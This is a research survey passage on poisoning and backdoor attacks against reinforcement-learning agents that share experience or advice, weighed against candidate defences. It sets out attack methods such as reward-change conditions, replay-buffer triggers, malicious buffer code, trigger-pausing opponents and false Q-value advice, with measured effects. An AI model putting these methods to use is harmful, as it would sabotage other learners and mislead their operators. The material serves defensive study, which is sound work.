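| Learner 1 plays B | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The attacker wants both learners to play A. Each learner earns one point more from A than from B, whatever the other does. A is therefore a dominant strategy for both, and the attacker doesn't have to change anything.

An attacker that treats each learner separately would miss this. It would see rewards of 3 and 1 for A and of 2 and 0 for B, but not the other learner's action, which explains the difference. Suppose the dataset contains each outcome in which one learner chooses A and the other B nine times, and each outcome in which they choose the same action once. A then averages 1.2 and B averages 1.8 for both learners. The attacker would have to alter both learners' rewards to make them choose A, although learners that take each other's actions into account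 would have chosen it anyway.

Wu and colleagues turn this into a general method. The attacker looks for the smallest total change in rewards that satisfies

R_i(π_i, a_−i) ≥ R_i(a_i, a_−i) + ι

for every learner i, every alternative a_i to its target action π_i, and every combination a_−i of the other learners' actions. The small margin ι makes the target strictly better. With several steps, Q-values replace the rewards R. The target becomes a dominant-strategy equilibrium, in which no learner can gain by deviating, whatever the others do. The attacker doesn't have to know the learning algorithms, only that the learners avoid actions that are worse in every case. Since real learners are uncertain about the game, the attacker makes the condition hold in every game that is plausible given the data. Standard software can solve the resulting problem efficiently, as a linear program.

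The saving isn't guaranteed, because the attacker may have to change a learner's rewards for every combination of the other learners' actions. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of learners. With ten learners and two actions each, there are 512 combinations for each learner. The method also needs data on every joint action in every state.

A peer in SUPER can add transitions but can't alter those that others collected, whereas Wu and colleagues' attacker can rewrite the whole dataset. SUPER's learners also store only their own actions, not their peers', and would average over their peers' behaviour much like the separate learners in the example. The efficient attack therefore doesn't directly apply to SUPER. Sharing data is still dangerous because learners that train on the same false transitions can all shift towards the attacker's target together.

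### How much false data it takes

*Ubiquitous Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge* (Zhao, Peña Queralta and colleagues, 2020) reports the closest experiment to pooled experience. Sixteen workers played copies of an Atari game and sent their experience to one central learner. A faulty worker performed the opposite of the action the policy chose. In Pong, a single worker that always did this stopped the policy from improving at all. Training still failed when the worker reversed 20% of its actions, was slightly unstable at 10%, and looked normal at 5%. In Breakout, reversing 10% was enough to prevent convergence.

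A share of 6.25% is close to the 5% that one peer supplies in SUPER, and these workers were malfunctioning rather than planning an attack. However, the learner used an actor-critic algorithm that trains on each batch of new experience and then discards it. A learner with a large buffer would average over much more data.

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration*, trained a DQN with prioritized replay to balance a pole on a cart, then began to falsify the states it observed. The agent recovered quickly when they falsified 20% or 40% of states, but not when they falsified 80% or all of them. At the higher rates, performance peaked briefly and then collapsed after about 50,000 steps, the time it took to overwrite the last clean experience in the buffer. This suggests that a replay buffer can absorb a lot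 of false data. But the falsified states only had to cause a wrong action, not a specific one, and the task was very simple.

More purposeful attacks can do damage with fewer changes. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) altered rewards in a small fraction of training steps and made DQN and several other algorithms learn poor policies in most of their tests. Their attacker knew neither the algorithm nor how the environment worked. It altered the rewards to fit a consistent false reward function, so the agent learned to do the wrong task well. Changing the same fraction of rewards at random would be much less effective. They also warn that testing a defence against weak attacks can create false confidence, which is a good reason not to rely on the cart-and-pole result.

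How much an attacker must change also depends on the task. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses tasks in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on a set of features. The attacker leaves the rewards for its target behaviour alone and changes only those for other actions. If this can make the target behaviour strictly best, the attack requires little change, because a competent learner soon stops taking the other actions. In some tasks it can't, because actions share features and lowering the value of one also lowers the value of another. The amount of change needed to attack these tasks grows in proportion to the length of training, even if the learner has no defence. The paper derives a test that distinguishes the two kinds of task, and the test predicted how hard the benchmark environments were to poison. A peer that sends false transitions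 could also forge next states, so a task that the test classes as hard to poison might still be vulnerable to such a peer.

Recent work on poisoning has mostly studied other kinds of attack. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) reviews earlier attacks on single agents, on multiagent learning through corrupted rewards or actions, and on federated learning, but none on transitions exchanged by peers. In *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), some malicious agents corrupt their own recorded experience, but they send only policy updates to the server.

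The closest recent experiment is in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026). Three language-model agents answer questions after two rounds of debate and keep a shared memory of past collaboration. A malicious member gets three chances by default to plant false records, then refers to them when a later question makes them relevant. The agents retrieve these records when answering but don't train on them, so removing a record should also remove its influence. The effect of a false transition is harder to undo once it has changed a Q-value.

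### Candidate defences

The simplest defence is to reject any transition whose reward falls outside the known range. Clipping rewards to that range also limits the damage from extreme values. But Wu and colleagues show that their attack still works when every reward must stay between −b and b, as long as the dataset covers each joint action well enough, because the attacker can set rewards near b for the target action and near −b for the others. Checking the reward range also doesn't detect a false next state.

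A receiver can also compare a peer's transition with its own experience. If it has entered the aisle 50 times and never found a reward there, it has good reason to discard a transition that includes one. But sharing helps most in states the receiver hasn't visited, where it has nothing to compare. Other agents' movements also make honest transitions vary, so a strict check would discard some of them. Discarding every surprising transition would be even worse, since SUPER deliberately selects surprising ones. The receiver could check an important claim by repeating the action itself, but this would use a step and carry whatever risk the action involves.

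Signatures can't show that a transition is true, but they can reliably attach it to a sender. The receiver can then cap each peer's contribution and remove a peer's data once it is caught lying. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, show that knowing the source is worth much more than that. In their setting, agents send experience to a central server, and some of them are Byzantine and may collude. The server estimates each quantity it needs in four steps:

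1. It computes a separate average for each agent's data.
2. It caps the sizes of the largest batches. With five agents of whom one is Byzantine, the cap is the third-largest batch, so if four agents send 20 samples and one sends 2,000, the 2,000 count as 20.
3. It gives each average a margin of error and finds the largest group of agents whose ranges all overlap.
4. It averages over that group, weighted by the capped sizes.

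If the server knows which agent sent each sample, the error that attackers can cause shrinks as every agent sends more data, falling by a factor of ten when each sends 100 times as much. If the server doesn't know, a fixed fraction of false samples causes an error that remains however much data the agents send. The online version of the method tolerates up to three Byzantine agents out of ten.

Chen and colleagues prove this for problems small enough to fit in a table. They assume that honest agents all follow the same policy and report representative samples, but agents in SUPER follow different policies and send only their most surprising transitions. Honest peers may therefore disagree, and a receiver may mistake a rare but real discovery for an attack. The receiver could also ask its peers for a small random sample of transitions as a check, though nobody seems to have tested this.

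Certified defences guarantee a result for any false data up to a certain amount. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) starts from a fixed dataset of rollouts (complete recorded attempts at a task). A hash function assigns each rollout to one of, say, 50 parts, and the learner trains a separate policy on each part. The 50 policies then vote on every action. Each false rollout can corrupt only one policy, so K false rollouts can change at most K votes. Moving one vote from the winner to the runner-up cuts the lead by two, so the chosen action cannot change if the winner leads by more than 2K. If the vote is 35 to 15, for example, nine false rollouts cannot change the action.

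This works badly for a stream of single transitions. A peer that sends one every ten steps sends 50 in a 500-step episode, which could reach all 50 parts. Splitting the data by sender would suit SUPER better, because a peer could then corrupt only one policy however much it sent. But each policy would learn from only one agent's data, losing much of the benefit of sharing.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add random noise during training instead, so that no small set of records can have much influence on the policy. In the Atari game Freeway, they guarantee that performance falls by less than half if up to 7.17% of rollouts are false, and in Breakout the limit is 2.05%. They report corresponding limits of 0.008% and 0.0075% for COPA. The gap may be partly an artefact, since their Freeway dataset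 has 976 rollouts and 0.008% of that is less than one rollout. Without any attack, the highest noise level tested lowered the DQN's average score from 20.1 to 16.0 in Freeway and from 385 to 268 in Breakout.

The guarantee for individual records is the relevant one for shared transitions. Liu, Cullen and colleagues report that it covers about ten times as many transitions as rollouts. In Freeway that would be roughly 700 out of two million transitions, or 0.035%. By comparison, one malicious peer in Pursuit that kept to a bandwidth of 0.1 would supply about 7,000 of the 120,000 transitions in a receiver's buffer, or nearly 6%.

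## Backdoors planted in stored experience

The false transitions described so far make an agent worse at its task, which its owner can notice. A backdoor is harder to notice because the agent performs well until a chosen trigger appears, such as a coloured patch in a camera image or an opponent that stands still for four steps. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, planted a backdoor in a simulated hopping robot. The robot scored 3,410 without the trigger and 610 with it, compared with 3,486 for a normal agent.

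Ordinary evaluation can reveal a backdoor only if the trigger appears by chance. If the trigger appears in one episode in 10,000, a test of 1,000 episodes has about a 10% chance of including it. Even then, because evaluation averages the score over all the episodes, one failed episode would lower an average of positive scores by only 0.1%.

### How a trigger becomes linked to an action

A learner treats a warehouse aisle with yellow tape on the floor as a different state from the same aisle without tape. Suppose that in the plain aisle the Q-value is 5 for driving forward and 1 for reversing. An attacker adds transitions in which the robot reverses in the taped aisle, receives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The Q-value for reversing there rises towards 10, while the values for the plain aisle stay the same. The robot then drives forward as usual in the plain aisle but reverses when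 there is tape on the floor.

False transitions about the plain aisle would conflict with the robot's own experience, but no genuine transition contradicts those about the taped aisle, because nobody puts down tape during training. The inflated value also doesn't spread to other states, because bootstrapping passes it back only along transitions that lead to the taped aisle, and no genuine transition does. In a DQN, the value can still spread to the plain aisle, because the network gives similar states similar values. The network needs enough examples with and without the trigger to tell the two aisles apart.

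*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) credits TrojDRL (Kiourti and colleagues, 2019) as the first demonstration of a backdoor in a deep reinforcement learner, though Yang and colleagues released a similar study the same year. TrojDRL adds a small patch to some of the images the agent sees in training and raises the reward when the agent responds with the attacker's chosen action. In the *BehaviorGuard* tests, an agent with a TrojDRL backdoor averaged 445 points in the Atari game Breakout, but only 33 when a 3 × 3 pixel patch appeared.

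The same approach works on stored data. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) poisons up to 5% of a fixed dataset, choosing the transitions with the largest TD errors because these influence the Q-values most. It gives each one an unusual but valid state, a harmful action and a high reward. Its reported success rates are clearly higher than those of earlier attacks, including one that chose transitions at random. SUPER uses much the same criterion to select transitions for sharing, so it relays the ones this attacker would want to poison.

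### Changing only the rewards

Zhang, Lu and colleagues assume an attacker that can read the replay buffer and change the rewards in it, but not the states or actions. The attacker doesn't know the learning algorithm or how the environment works. It first chooses a target policy π†, which matches a normal agent's policy in ordinary states and picks a harmful action in triggered ones. It then looks for the smallest reward changes that satisfy

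Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε

for every state s and every other action a. This resembles the condition in Wu and colleagues' attack on shared datasets. The margin ε, which here has nothing to do with privacy, controls how strongly the agent prefers the target action.

Since the attacker can't add a trigger to the stored states, it uses states that the agent rarely reaches. For the hopping robot, Hopper, the trigger is a head angle between 3 and 4 degrees. After training, the attacker activates the backdoor by falsifying the reading for that angle. The table compares backdoored agents with normal ones, with and without the trigger:

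| Task | ε | Change in score without the trigger | Change in score with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.25 | −6.7% | −85.0% |
| Hopper | 0.5 | −2.2% | −82.3% |
| Walker2D (a two-legged robot) | 0.25 | −4.6% | −71.3% |
| Walker2D | 0.5 | −25.6% | −84.9% |
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 0.5 | −2.3% | −25.7% |
| CartPole | 4.0 | −0.6% | −70.7% |

No single margin worked well in every task. At 0.5, the backdoor was hardly noticeable in Hopper but reduced the normal score in Walker2D by a quarter. An attacker would have to tune the margin for each task, and a poor choice could reveal the attack.

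Zhang, Lu and colleagues also compared their reward changes in CartPole with those of three simpler attacks. Their changes were 59% smaller than those of the next-best attack in triggered states, but only 10% smaller when averaged over all states, because the method spreads small changes over many ordinary states. A check for large, isolated changes would therefore probably miss them.

These results come from an attacker with access to every reward the agent trains on, whereas a single peer in SUPER would normally supply only a small part of them. Also, only the CartPole agent used deep Q-learning. The two robots used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which discards each batch of experience after training on it, so their results provide little evidence of how long poison lasts in a large buffer.

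A peer that shares transitions controls the states and actions in its messages as well as the rewards. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) shows how much this control helps an attacker. According to the paper, earlier attacks used rewards far outside the possible range and failed once the learner enforced that range. The new attack inserts the trigger into past observations and replaces actions that led to high returns with the attacker's target action. The agent then credits the target action with a return that another action earned. This attack succeeded 100% of the time in several environments while keeping rewards within the allowed range.

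SleeperNets, an earlier attack summarised in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), chooses which states and rewards to poison after an episode ends. A peer in SUPER could do the same, because each peer collects a batch of transitions before sending any. The same paper also demonstrates backdoors with printed triggers on a real wheeled robot, so the threat isn't limited to simulations.

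### A compromised buffer

An attacker can also poison the software that stores the experience. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) presents TrojanentRL, an attack that uses a malicious version of the rollout buffer, the component that holds an agent's recent experience until the next update. When a white patch appears in the corner of the game image, the buffer alters the observations and rewards that the agent learns from. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's computer, because developers often download such components from public repositories and rarely read the code.

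Vyas and colleagues tested TrojanentRL on six Atari games. Without the trigger, the agents kept between 76% and 100% of a normal agent's score. The backdoor wasn't always well hidden, since an owner who knew the normal score in Seaquest would probably notice the 24% loss there. With the trigger, scores fell by between 41% (Breakout) and 100% (Pong), and the agents chose the attacker's target action between 23% and 100% of the time. The lowest rate was in Space Invaders, where the score still fell by 78%.

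Vyas and colleagues argue that the backdoor survives complete retraining, because a new agent trained with the same buffer would learn it too, even if the developer changed the network. The argument is convincing, but their main experiments don't test it, and it holds only while the malicious component stays in use. Replacing the buffer code and then retraining on clean data should remove the backdoor.

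### Only legitimate interaction

Some attackers don't touch the victim's rewards at all. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes a backdoor that a malicious simulator can plant without altering or even reading them. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, go further with an attack presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. Their attacker supplies a ready-made opponent for the victim to train against, and this opponent makes only moves that the game allows. It works as follows:

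1. The opponent plays normally and tries to win.
2. Occasionally, it does nothing for four steps, which is the trigger.
3. It watches what the victim does next. In Pong, the attacker wants four downward moves. In Boxing and Surround, it wants the victim to do nothing for four steps.
4. If the victim does this, the opponent loses on purpose until the victim has gained a set amount of reward. Otherwise it goes back to playing normally.

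The victim learns that a certain response to a pause tends to bring reward. After training, any opponent that knows the trigger can pause, wait for the harmful response and exploit it.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues trained victims with DQN and with PPO. Some used a convolutional network (CNN), which saw only the last ten frames, and others an LSTM, a network that can remember further back. These are the DQN results when the opponent started the trigger with a probability of 3%:

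| Game | Network | Trigger success rate | Score without triggers | Score when triggers fill 30% of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | CNN | 31.4% | 13.0 | 8.6 |
| Pong | LSTM | 39.0% | 14.0 | 5.5 |
| Boxing | CNN | 33.8% | 78.3 | 56.2 |
| Boxing | LSTM | 86.5% | 80.5 | 27.4 |
| Surround | CNN | 53.4% | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| Surround | LSTM | 84.4% | 9.3 | 1.3 |

*Fox in the Henhouse* reports a peak success rate above 90% and an 80% fall in the victim's score, with 3% of the training data corrupted. The peak, 91.3%, comes from a PPO agent with an LSTM in Boxing. Its score fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when the opponent spent 30% of its time on the trigger, but only to 67.9 at 10%. Most of the other agents were less vulnerable. LSTM agents were more vulnerable than CNN agents in every game, probably because the reward for the harmful response arrives several steps later and an agent with a longer memory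 can connect the response to the reward.

The attack also worsened normal play. In Pong, a PPO agent with a CNN scored 18.9 without the attack and 15.3 with it. Lowering the trigger probability to 1% brought the score back to 18.8 and only reduced the attack's success rate from 34.4% to 33.4%. At least in this case, a cautious attacker could therefore corrupt much less than 3% of the data and succeed almost as often.

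More access would have helped the attacker only a little. TrojDRL, which rewrites the victim's observations and rewards, reached 99.1% in the Boxing test where the attack peaked at 91.3%.

This attack is a particular problem for shared experience because every transition the victim stores is true. The opponent really paused, the victim responded, and the reward was real, so checking the reward range or replaying the transition would find nothing wrong. If the victim then shared its experience, its signature would correctly identify it as the sender, and the malicious opponent would not appear in the record. The sudden winning streaks could also produce transitions with large TD errors, which SUPER would favour for sharing. Nobody seems to have tested whether the backdoor would spread this way.

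### One backdoored agent in a cooperative team

One backdoored agent can make a whole cooperative team fail. In *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yan and Liu (2024) retrain one member of a team that already plays well. They keep its ordinary episodes in a clean replay buffer and episodes containing the trigger in a poisoned one. The trigger is a short sequence of movements by an enemy unit near the agent. For a set period after the trigger, they reverse the agent's reward, so results that are bad for the team earn a high reward. They also reward the agent for actions that change what its teammates do next. The attack reached a success rate of 91.6% in simulated StarCraft battles.

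Its successor, *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), replaces the reversed reward with one that rises as the teammates get closer to a situation recorded during an earlier failure. The agent trained on the poisoned buffer only 5% of the time in two of the three StarCraft maps and 2% of the time in the third.

A team of eight agents trained with VDN, which sums the agents' Q-values into a team value, won 95.6% of its battles without a backdoor. With one backdoored member, it won 93.7% when the trigger was absent and 3.1% when it was present. Fang and colleagues report this relative fall in the win rate as a 96.7% attack success rate. With three agents, the triggered team never won. Teams trained with MAPPO, a multiagent version of PPO, did somewhat better but still won only 13% to 18% of triggered battles.

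The backdoored agent typically left the fight but stayed within sight of its teammates. Some of them moved to bad positions in response, and the enemy then killed the divided team. The success rate was 16.4% when Fang and colleagues rewarded the agent only for changing its teammates' next actions, but 84.4% when they rewarded it only for bringing teammates closer to failure. Most of the damage therefore came from steering the team over many steps.

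BLAST harms the team through the backdoored agent's behaviour. Fang and colleagues froze the teammates' policies while they planted the backdoor, and the teammates never trained on poisoned data. The teammates failed because they had learned to coordinate with an agent that suddenly stopped cooperating. Even a perfect filter on shared transitions would therefore not stop BLAST.

If the team also shared data, the attacker would have a second route, because the backdoored agent could send its poisoned transitions to its teammates, and they might learn the same backdoor. SUPER requires all agents to have the same possible observations and actions, which would make this easier because the others could also recognise a trigger that one agent can recognise. BLAST needed to poison only 2% to 5% of training, and one peer in SUPER can supply about 5% of a receiver's data. The comparison is only suggestive,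 since BLAST's figure is the chance that a whole training batch comes from the poisoned buffer. No published experiment appears to have tested whether backdoors spread between teammates through a replay buffer.

### Defences

Further training on clean experience may not remove a backdoor. Liu, Cullen and colleagues trained a backdoored Surround agent for another 128,000 steps against normal opponents, and the trigger success rate fell only from 83.2% to 69.5%. Presumably, normal opponents rarely produced the trigger, so the agent had little chance to unlearn its response.

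BIRD, a defence from 2023, tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a pattern that makes the agent's reward collapse, and then retrains the agent. Fang and colleagues tested its detection step on BLAST with three algorithms on three maps, and it found the backdoor in only two of the nine cases. BIRD looks for a fall in reward while the suspected trigger is present, but a BLAST agent starts to misbehave afterwards. Two older methods that compare activity inside the network also failed to separate poisoned samples from clean ones.

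BehaviorGuard monitors the agent's action probabilities instead of looking for a trigger. Yu, Yin and colleagues first run the agent in clean conditions and record the mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k of the probability it gives each action k. At every later step, they calculate a drift score from the current probabilities p_k:

D = ½ Σ_k [(p_k − μ_k) / σ_k]²

Suppose an agent's three actions normally have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. The score is 1 if the probabilities become 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and 112.5 if they become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. A step counts as abnormal if its score exceeds 95% of the scores from clean runs. After five abnormal steps in a row, BehaviorGuard starts replacing the agent's actions, each with a probability of one half. The replacement is the most common action at the same point in clean runs. The version for teams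 also tracks how quickly the drift changes.

Yu, Yin and colleagues compared it with several defences, including SHINE, which reconstructs the trigger and retrains the agent. The first two rows are game scores and the others are win rates:

| Task | No trigger or defence | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, SHINE | Trigger, BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 571 | 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 952 | 783 |
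| Run-To-Goal, a two-player contest | 49.9% | 18.8% | 45.2% | 49.7% |
| Cooperative team trained with QMIX | 99.1% | 21.9% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Cooperative team trained with COMA | 95.1% | 35.7% | 88.1% | 94.2% |

SHINE did better than BehaviorGuard in three of these five tasks, but it took an average of 6.75 hours in the Atari tests, compared with 35 minutes for BehaviorGuard. BehaviorGuard's advantage was larger against triggers spread over several steps. In cooperative teams with a trigger similar to BLAST's, BehaviorGuard recovered 95% of the lost performance, while SHINE recovered 84% and BIRD 82%. Yu, Yin and colleagues did not test BehaviorGuard on BLAST itself.

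The replacement action depends on the time step and ignores the current state. That may be good enough in games that unfold almost the same way every time, but a robot that repeated its usual turn at step 200 could hit an obstacle. The five-step delay could also be too long to stop the supply-chain attack, because the harmful response lasts only four steps and could be over before BehaviorGuard intervened, unless the drift began during the trigger.

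BehaviorGuard also needs an up-to-date record of clean behaviour. Yu, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that new opponents or an updated policy may require recalibration, and that they haven't tested attackers who deliberately keep the drift small. Agents that share experience update their policies constantly, so the record would soon be out of date. If the agent had already learned the backdoor, recalibrating could make some of the backdoor's effects look normal.

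*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator to search for sequences of opponent actions that make the agent's score collapse, then plans a safer response when such a sequence appears while the agent is in use. The search found the backdoor in more than 99% of tests with simulated humanoid fighters, and replanning raised the win rate from 35% to 53%. The method needs a reasonably accurate simulator but no access to the agent's network or training data. The owner would have to repeat the search as the agent learned.

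BehaviorGuard and Plan2Cleanse both leave the policy and the stored data unchanged. If agents share experience, a poisoned transition could remain in the replay buffer after its effects have been suppressed, and the agents could train on it again.

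## False Q-values from a malicious advisor

A dishonest agent can lie about Q-values when its peers ask for them, without needing false transitions or hidden triggers. The advisee asks for Q-values just before choosing an action and uses them directly to compare its options, so a false value can affect that choice immediately, whereas a false transition works gradually through the replay buffer.

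### How the lie works

In the attack that Hossain and colleagues describe, the malicious advisor picks a misleading action a_m and reports Q-values that satisfy

Q(s, a_m) > Q(s, a)

for every other action a. An advisee that believes the report takes a_m. By doing this in one state after another, the advisor can lead the advisee to a place of its own choosing.

As with false transitions, a lie that makes a good action look bad lasts longer than one that makes a bad action look good. Suppose an advisee uses PSAF, where a received Q-value replaces its own, and has correctly learned that the good action in some cell is worth 6 and the bad one 3. If a liar reports 10 for the bad action, the advisee tries it, and at a learning rate of 0.1, nine tries bring the value back below 6. If the liar instead reports 0 for the good action, the advisee switches to the bad action and receives the 3 it expected,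 so its rewards don't reveal the lie. It returns to the good action only when it explores. With four actions and 8% of moves chosen at random, that happens on 2% of visits, and the advisee needs seven such tries to lift the value back above 3. By this calculation, the lie lasts for about 350 visits. A report of 0 is also hard to notice, since honest advisors often have values near zero for cells they have rarely visited.

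Hossain and colleagues point out that a simple anomaly detector at the advisee's end might catch a malicious advisor that always reports very large Q-values, but small lies may have no effect. Their simulated attacker shuffles its Q-values among the actions and adds noise about as large as the maximum reward. Shuffling is hard to detect because it assigns the same values, such as 6, 3, 2 and 1, to the wrong actions, so a check on their size or spread would not reveal it.

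The added noise is easier to detect. In the paper's grid worlds, reaching the goal earns 10, the discount factor is 0.8, and every agent knows where the goal is. An agent five steps away can therefore expect at most about 4.1 (10 × 0.8⁴), plus 0.5 if it passes a bonus cell on the way. An advisee that made this calculation could reject a reported value near 10 everywhere except right beside the goal. BRNES, the paper's defence, doesn't include this check.

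Cheng and Li (2021), in *Poisoning Attack for Inter-agent Transfer Learning*, treat the choice of false advice as an optimization problem. Their setting has one teacher (the advisor) and one student (the advisee), and the teacher recommends actions instead of sending Q-values. They tested three models of how the student queries the teacher, and the attacker significantly affected the student's performance in all three.

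Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Learning*, later built an adversary on the same principle. They describe its aim as lowering the victim's long-term reward without changing the immediate reward. In a maze where only the exit earns a reward, steps towards and away from the exit both earn 0, so the victim can't detect the lie from its next reward.

False advice is harder to deal with here than in the simpler problem studied in *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2020). In that problem, agents repeatedly choose among a fixed set of options and recommend the best one to each other, while malicious agents recommend whatever they like. There are no states, so an agent can try a recommended option a few times and see what reward it gives. In a maze, the effect of a wrong turn on reward appears many steps later, mixed with the effects of every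 other move.

A malicious advisor also needs to know only the advisee's current state, which the advisee must reveal to ask for advice, as Lei (2024) points out in *A Study on Learning Knowledge-based Security in Reinforcement Learning*. Attacks on observations or rewards usually require access to someone else's sensors. Lei argues that false advice is more practical than such attacks and potentially more destructive, because it acts directly on what the victim learns.

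### What blending does to a lie

BRNES uses a weighted mix instead of replacing the advisee's Q-value. The advisee averages the reports it receives for each action and then updates

Q ← wQ + (1 − w) · mean advice

with w = 0.85, so 15% of the new value comes from the advisors.

In the cell discussed earlier, the good action is worth 6 and the bad one 3. If the advisee and three honest advisors know this, but two more advisors report 0 for the good action and 10 for the bad one, the mean advice is 3.6 for the good action and 5.8 for the bad one. Each round of blending moves the advisee's values 15% of the remaining distance toward that mean. After one round, the values are 5.64 for the good action and 3.42 for the bad one, so the advisee still clearly prefers the good action. After five rounds they are 4.66 and 4.56. After six they are 4.51 and 4.74, and the advisee prefers the bad action.

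With one liar in five, the mean advice is 4.8 and 4.4. The ranking never flips, however many rounds there are, although the good action's lead shrinks from 3 towards 0.4. The table gives some other cases, all calculated without any learning by the advisee itself:

| Liars among five advisors | Their report for the good action | Their report for the bad action | Mean advice (good, bad) | Round in which the ranking flips |
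|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 3.6, 5.8 | 6th |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 3.6, 4.2 | 12th |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 4.8, 4.2 | Never |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 4.8, 4.4 | Never |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 4.8, 6.4 | 7th |

A single malicious advisor can therefore flip the ranking only by exaggerating. It has to report more than 12 for the bad action, which is more than an agent can earn in an entire episode of the BRNES grid worlds. Two malicious advisors can report 6 for the bad action, a value that honest agents also hold for some actions. They then need twelve rounds instead of six, but no single number looks odd. Swapping the two true values isn't enough while the malicious advisors are in the minority.

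The advisee's own learning gives only limited protection, because it corrects only the Q-value of the action that the advisee takes. Suppose that after each round of blending, the advisee takes its preferred action and moves that action's Q-value a tenth of the way back towards its true value. Against the liars in the top row, this delays the flip by one round, to the seventh. From then on, the advisee takes the bad action and keeps correcting its value, but each new round of advice pushes that value back up to about 4.8. The good action's value falls towards 3.6, interrupted only by occasional exploratory moves. The advisee can recover once the false advice stops, but not while it asks the same five advisors on every visit.

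Taking the median of the five reports would prevent all of this. The median is 6 for the good action and 3 for the bad one whether one or two advisors lie, however large the lies are. It fails once three of the five lie. The median is the simplest of a family of robust averages with a well-developed theory, and it would have been a natural choice for BRNES.

Blending also reduces the benefit of honest advice. An advisee that starts from 0 and receives the true Q-value of 6 from every advisor has an estimate of 0.9 after one round and 3.3 after five. PSAF would have given it 6 immediately.

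### Choosing whom to ask

An advisee that could tell good advisors from bad ones wouldn't have to dilute everybody's advice. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Differentially Private Malicious Agent Avoidance in Multiagent Advising Learning*, treat the choice of advisor as a multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts must divide a limited number of coins between trying new machines and playing the best one so far. Each potential advisor is a machine, and the payout is a reward that the advisee uses to score that advisor.

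Unusually, the method adds random noise to these rewards, using the tools of differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the outcome of a calculation. The purpose here is to limit how much any one agent can affect the choice of advisor, rather than to keep data secret. The agents also stop exchanging advice once they have used up the privacy budget.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *More Than Privacy*, a survey by the same group, explain the selection step through a standard rule called the exponential mechanism, although the original method adds Laplace noise. The rule chooses option i with a probability proportional to

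exp(ε q_i / 2Δq)

where q_i is the option's score, Δq is the most that one record can change a score, and ε is the privacy budget. Imagine three honest advisors with a score of 0.8, two liars with a score of 0.3, and Δq = 1. A random choice would pick a liar 40% of the time. The exponential mechanism picks one 34% of the time if ε is 1, and 5% of the time if ε is 10.

The scores filter out malicious advisors, and the noise weakens that filter. A small ε stops a malicious advisor from getting itself chosen all the time by lying, but it also stops an excellent advisor from being chosen much more often than a bad one. The guarantee covers one agent at a time, so if two agents collude, the factor by which they can change the odds rises from e^ε to e^(2ε).

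According to the survey, when malicious agents were present, the method earned more reward, converged faster and used fewer messages than broadcasting requests to all neighbours. The one drawback the survey lists is that the method reduces the influence of malicious agents without identifying them, so they stay in the pool and can be chosen again. The survey also describes the reward history as provided by neighbours. If this means that advisors report their own records, a malicious advisor could invent a good one.

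Hossain and colleagues object to this defence because a strategic attacker could use the noise in it to hide lies. This is their main reason for using blending instead.

### BRNES

BRNES uses blending and also restricts which agents the advisee may ask. Before each request, the advisee draws a square "neighbour zone" centred on its position and asks only the agents inside it. The square extends √(HW/N) cells in each direction, where H and W are the height and width of the grid and N is the number of agents. For ten agents on a 10 × 10 grid, this is about 3.2 cells. The zone moves with the advisee, and every agent starts each episode in a random cell, so a malicious advisor is unlikely to stay near the same advisee for long. Advisors also randomize their Q-values before sending them to protect their own privacy.

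The zone may hinder a liar that wants to target one particular agent, unless the liar follows its victim around the grid, but it does not reduce the liars' share of the advice. If four of the ten agents are malicious, an honest advisee has nine peers, four of them liars. When the agents are scattered at random, about three of the nine will be in its zone. The average share of liars there is still four in nine, but small groups vary more. In a zone with exactly three peers, the liars have a majority about 40% of the time, whereas they could never have one among all nine. Adding the zone could therefore make a median less reliable, although it does not affect the long-run average that BRNES uses.

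Honest advisors may also answer too rarely to outnumber malicious ones. In BRNES, an honest advisor answers only if it has visited the state more often than the advisee has, and even then only with a certain probability, while a malicious advisor can answer every time. If only three of the advisee's five honest peers qualified and all three answered, the four malicious advisors would outnumber them, even without a zone.

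The advisee has a budget of 100,000 requests and asks only about states it has already visited at least 100 times. Hossain and colleagues introduced this threshold to stop agents from using up their budget in the early episodes. It probably also improves security, since an advisee already has a fairly accurate Q-value after 100 visits. But it delays advice until after the period when a new agent needs it most.

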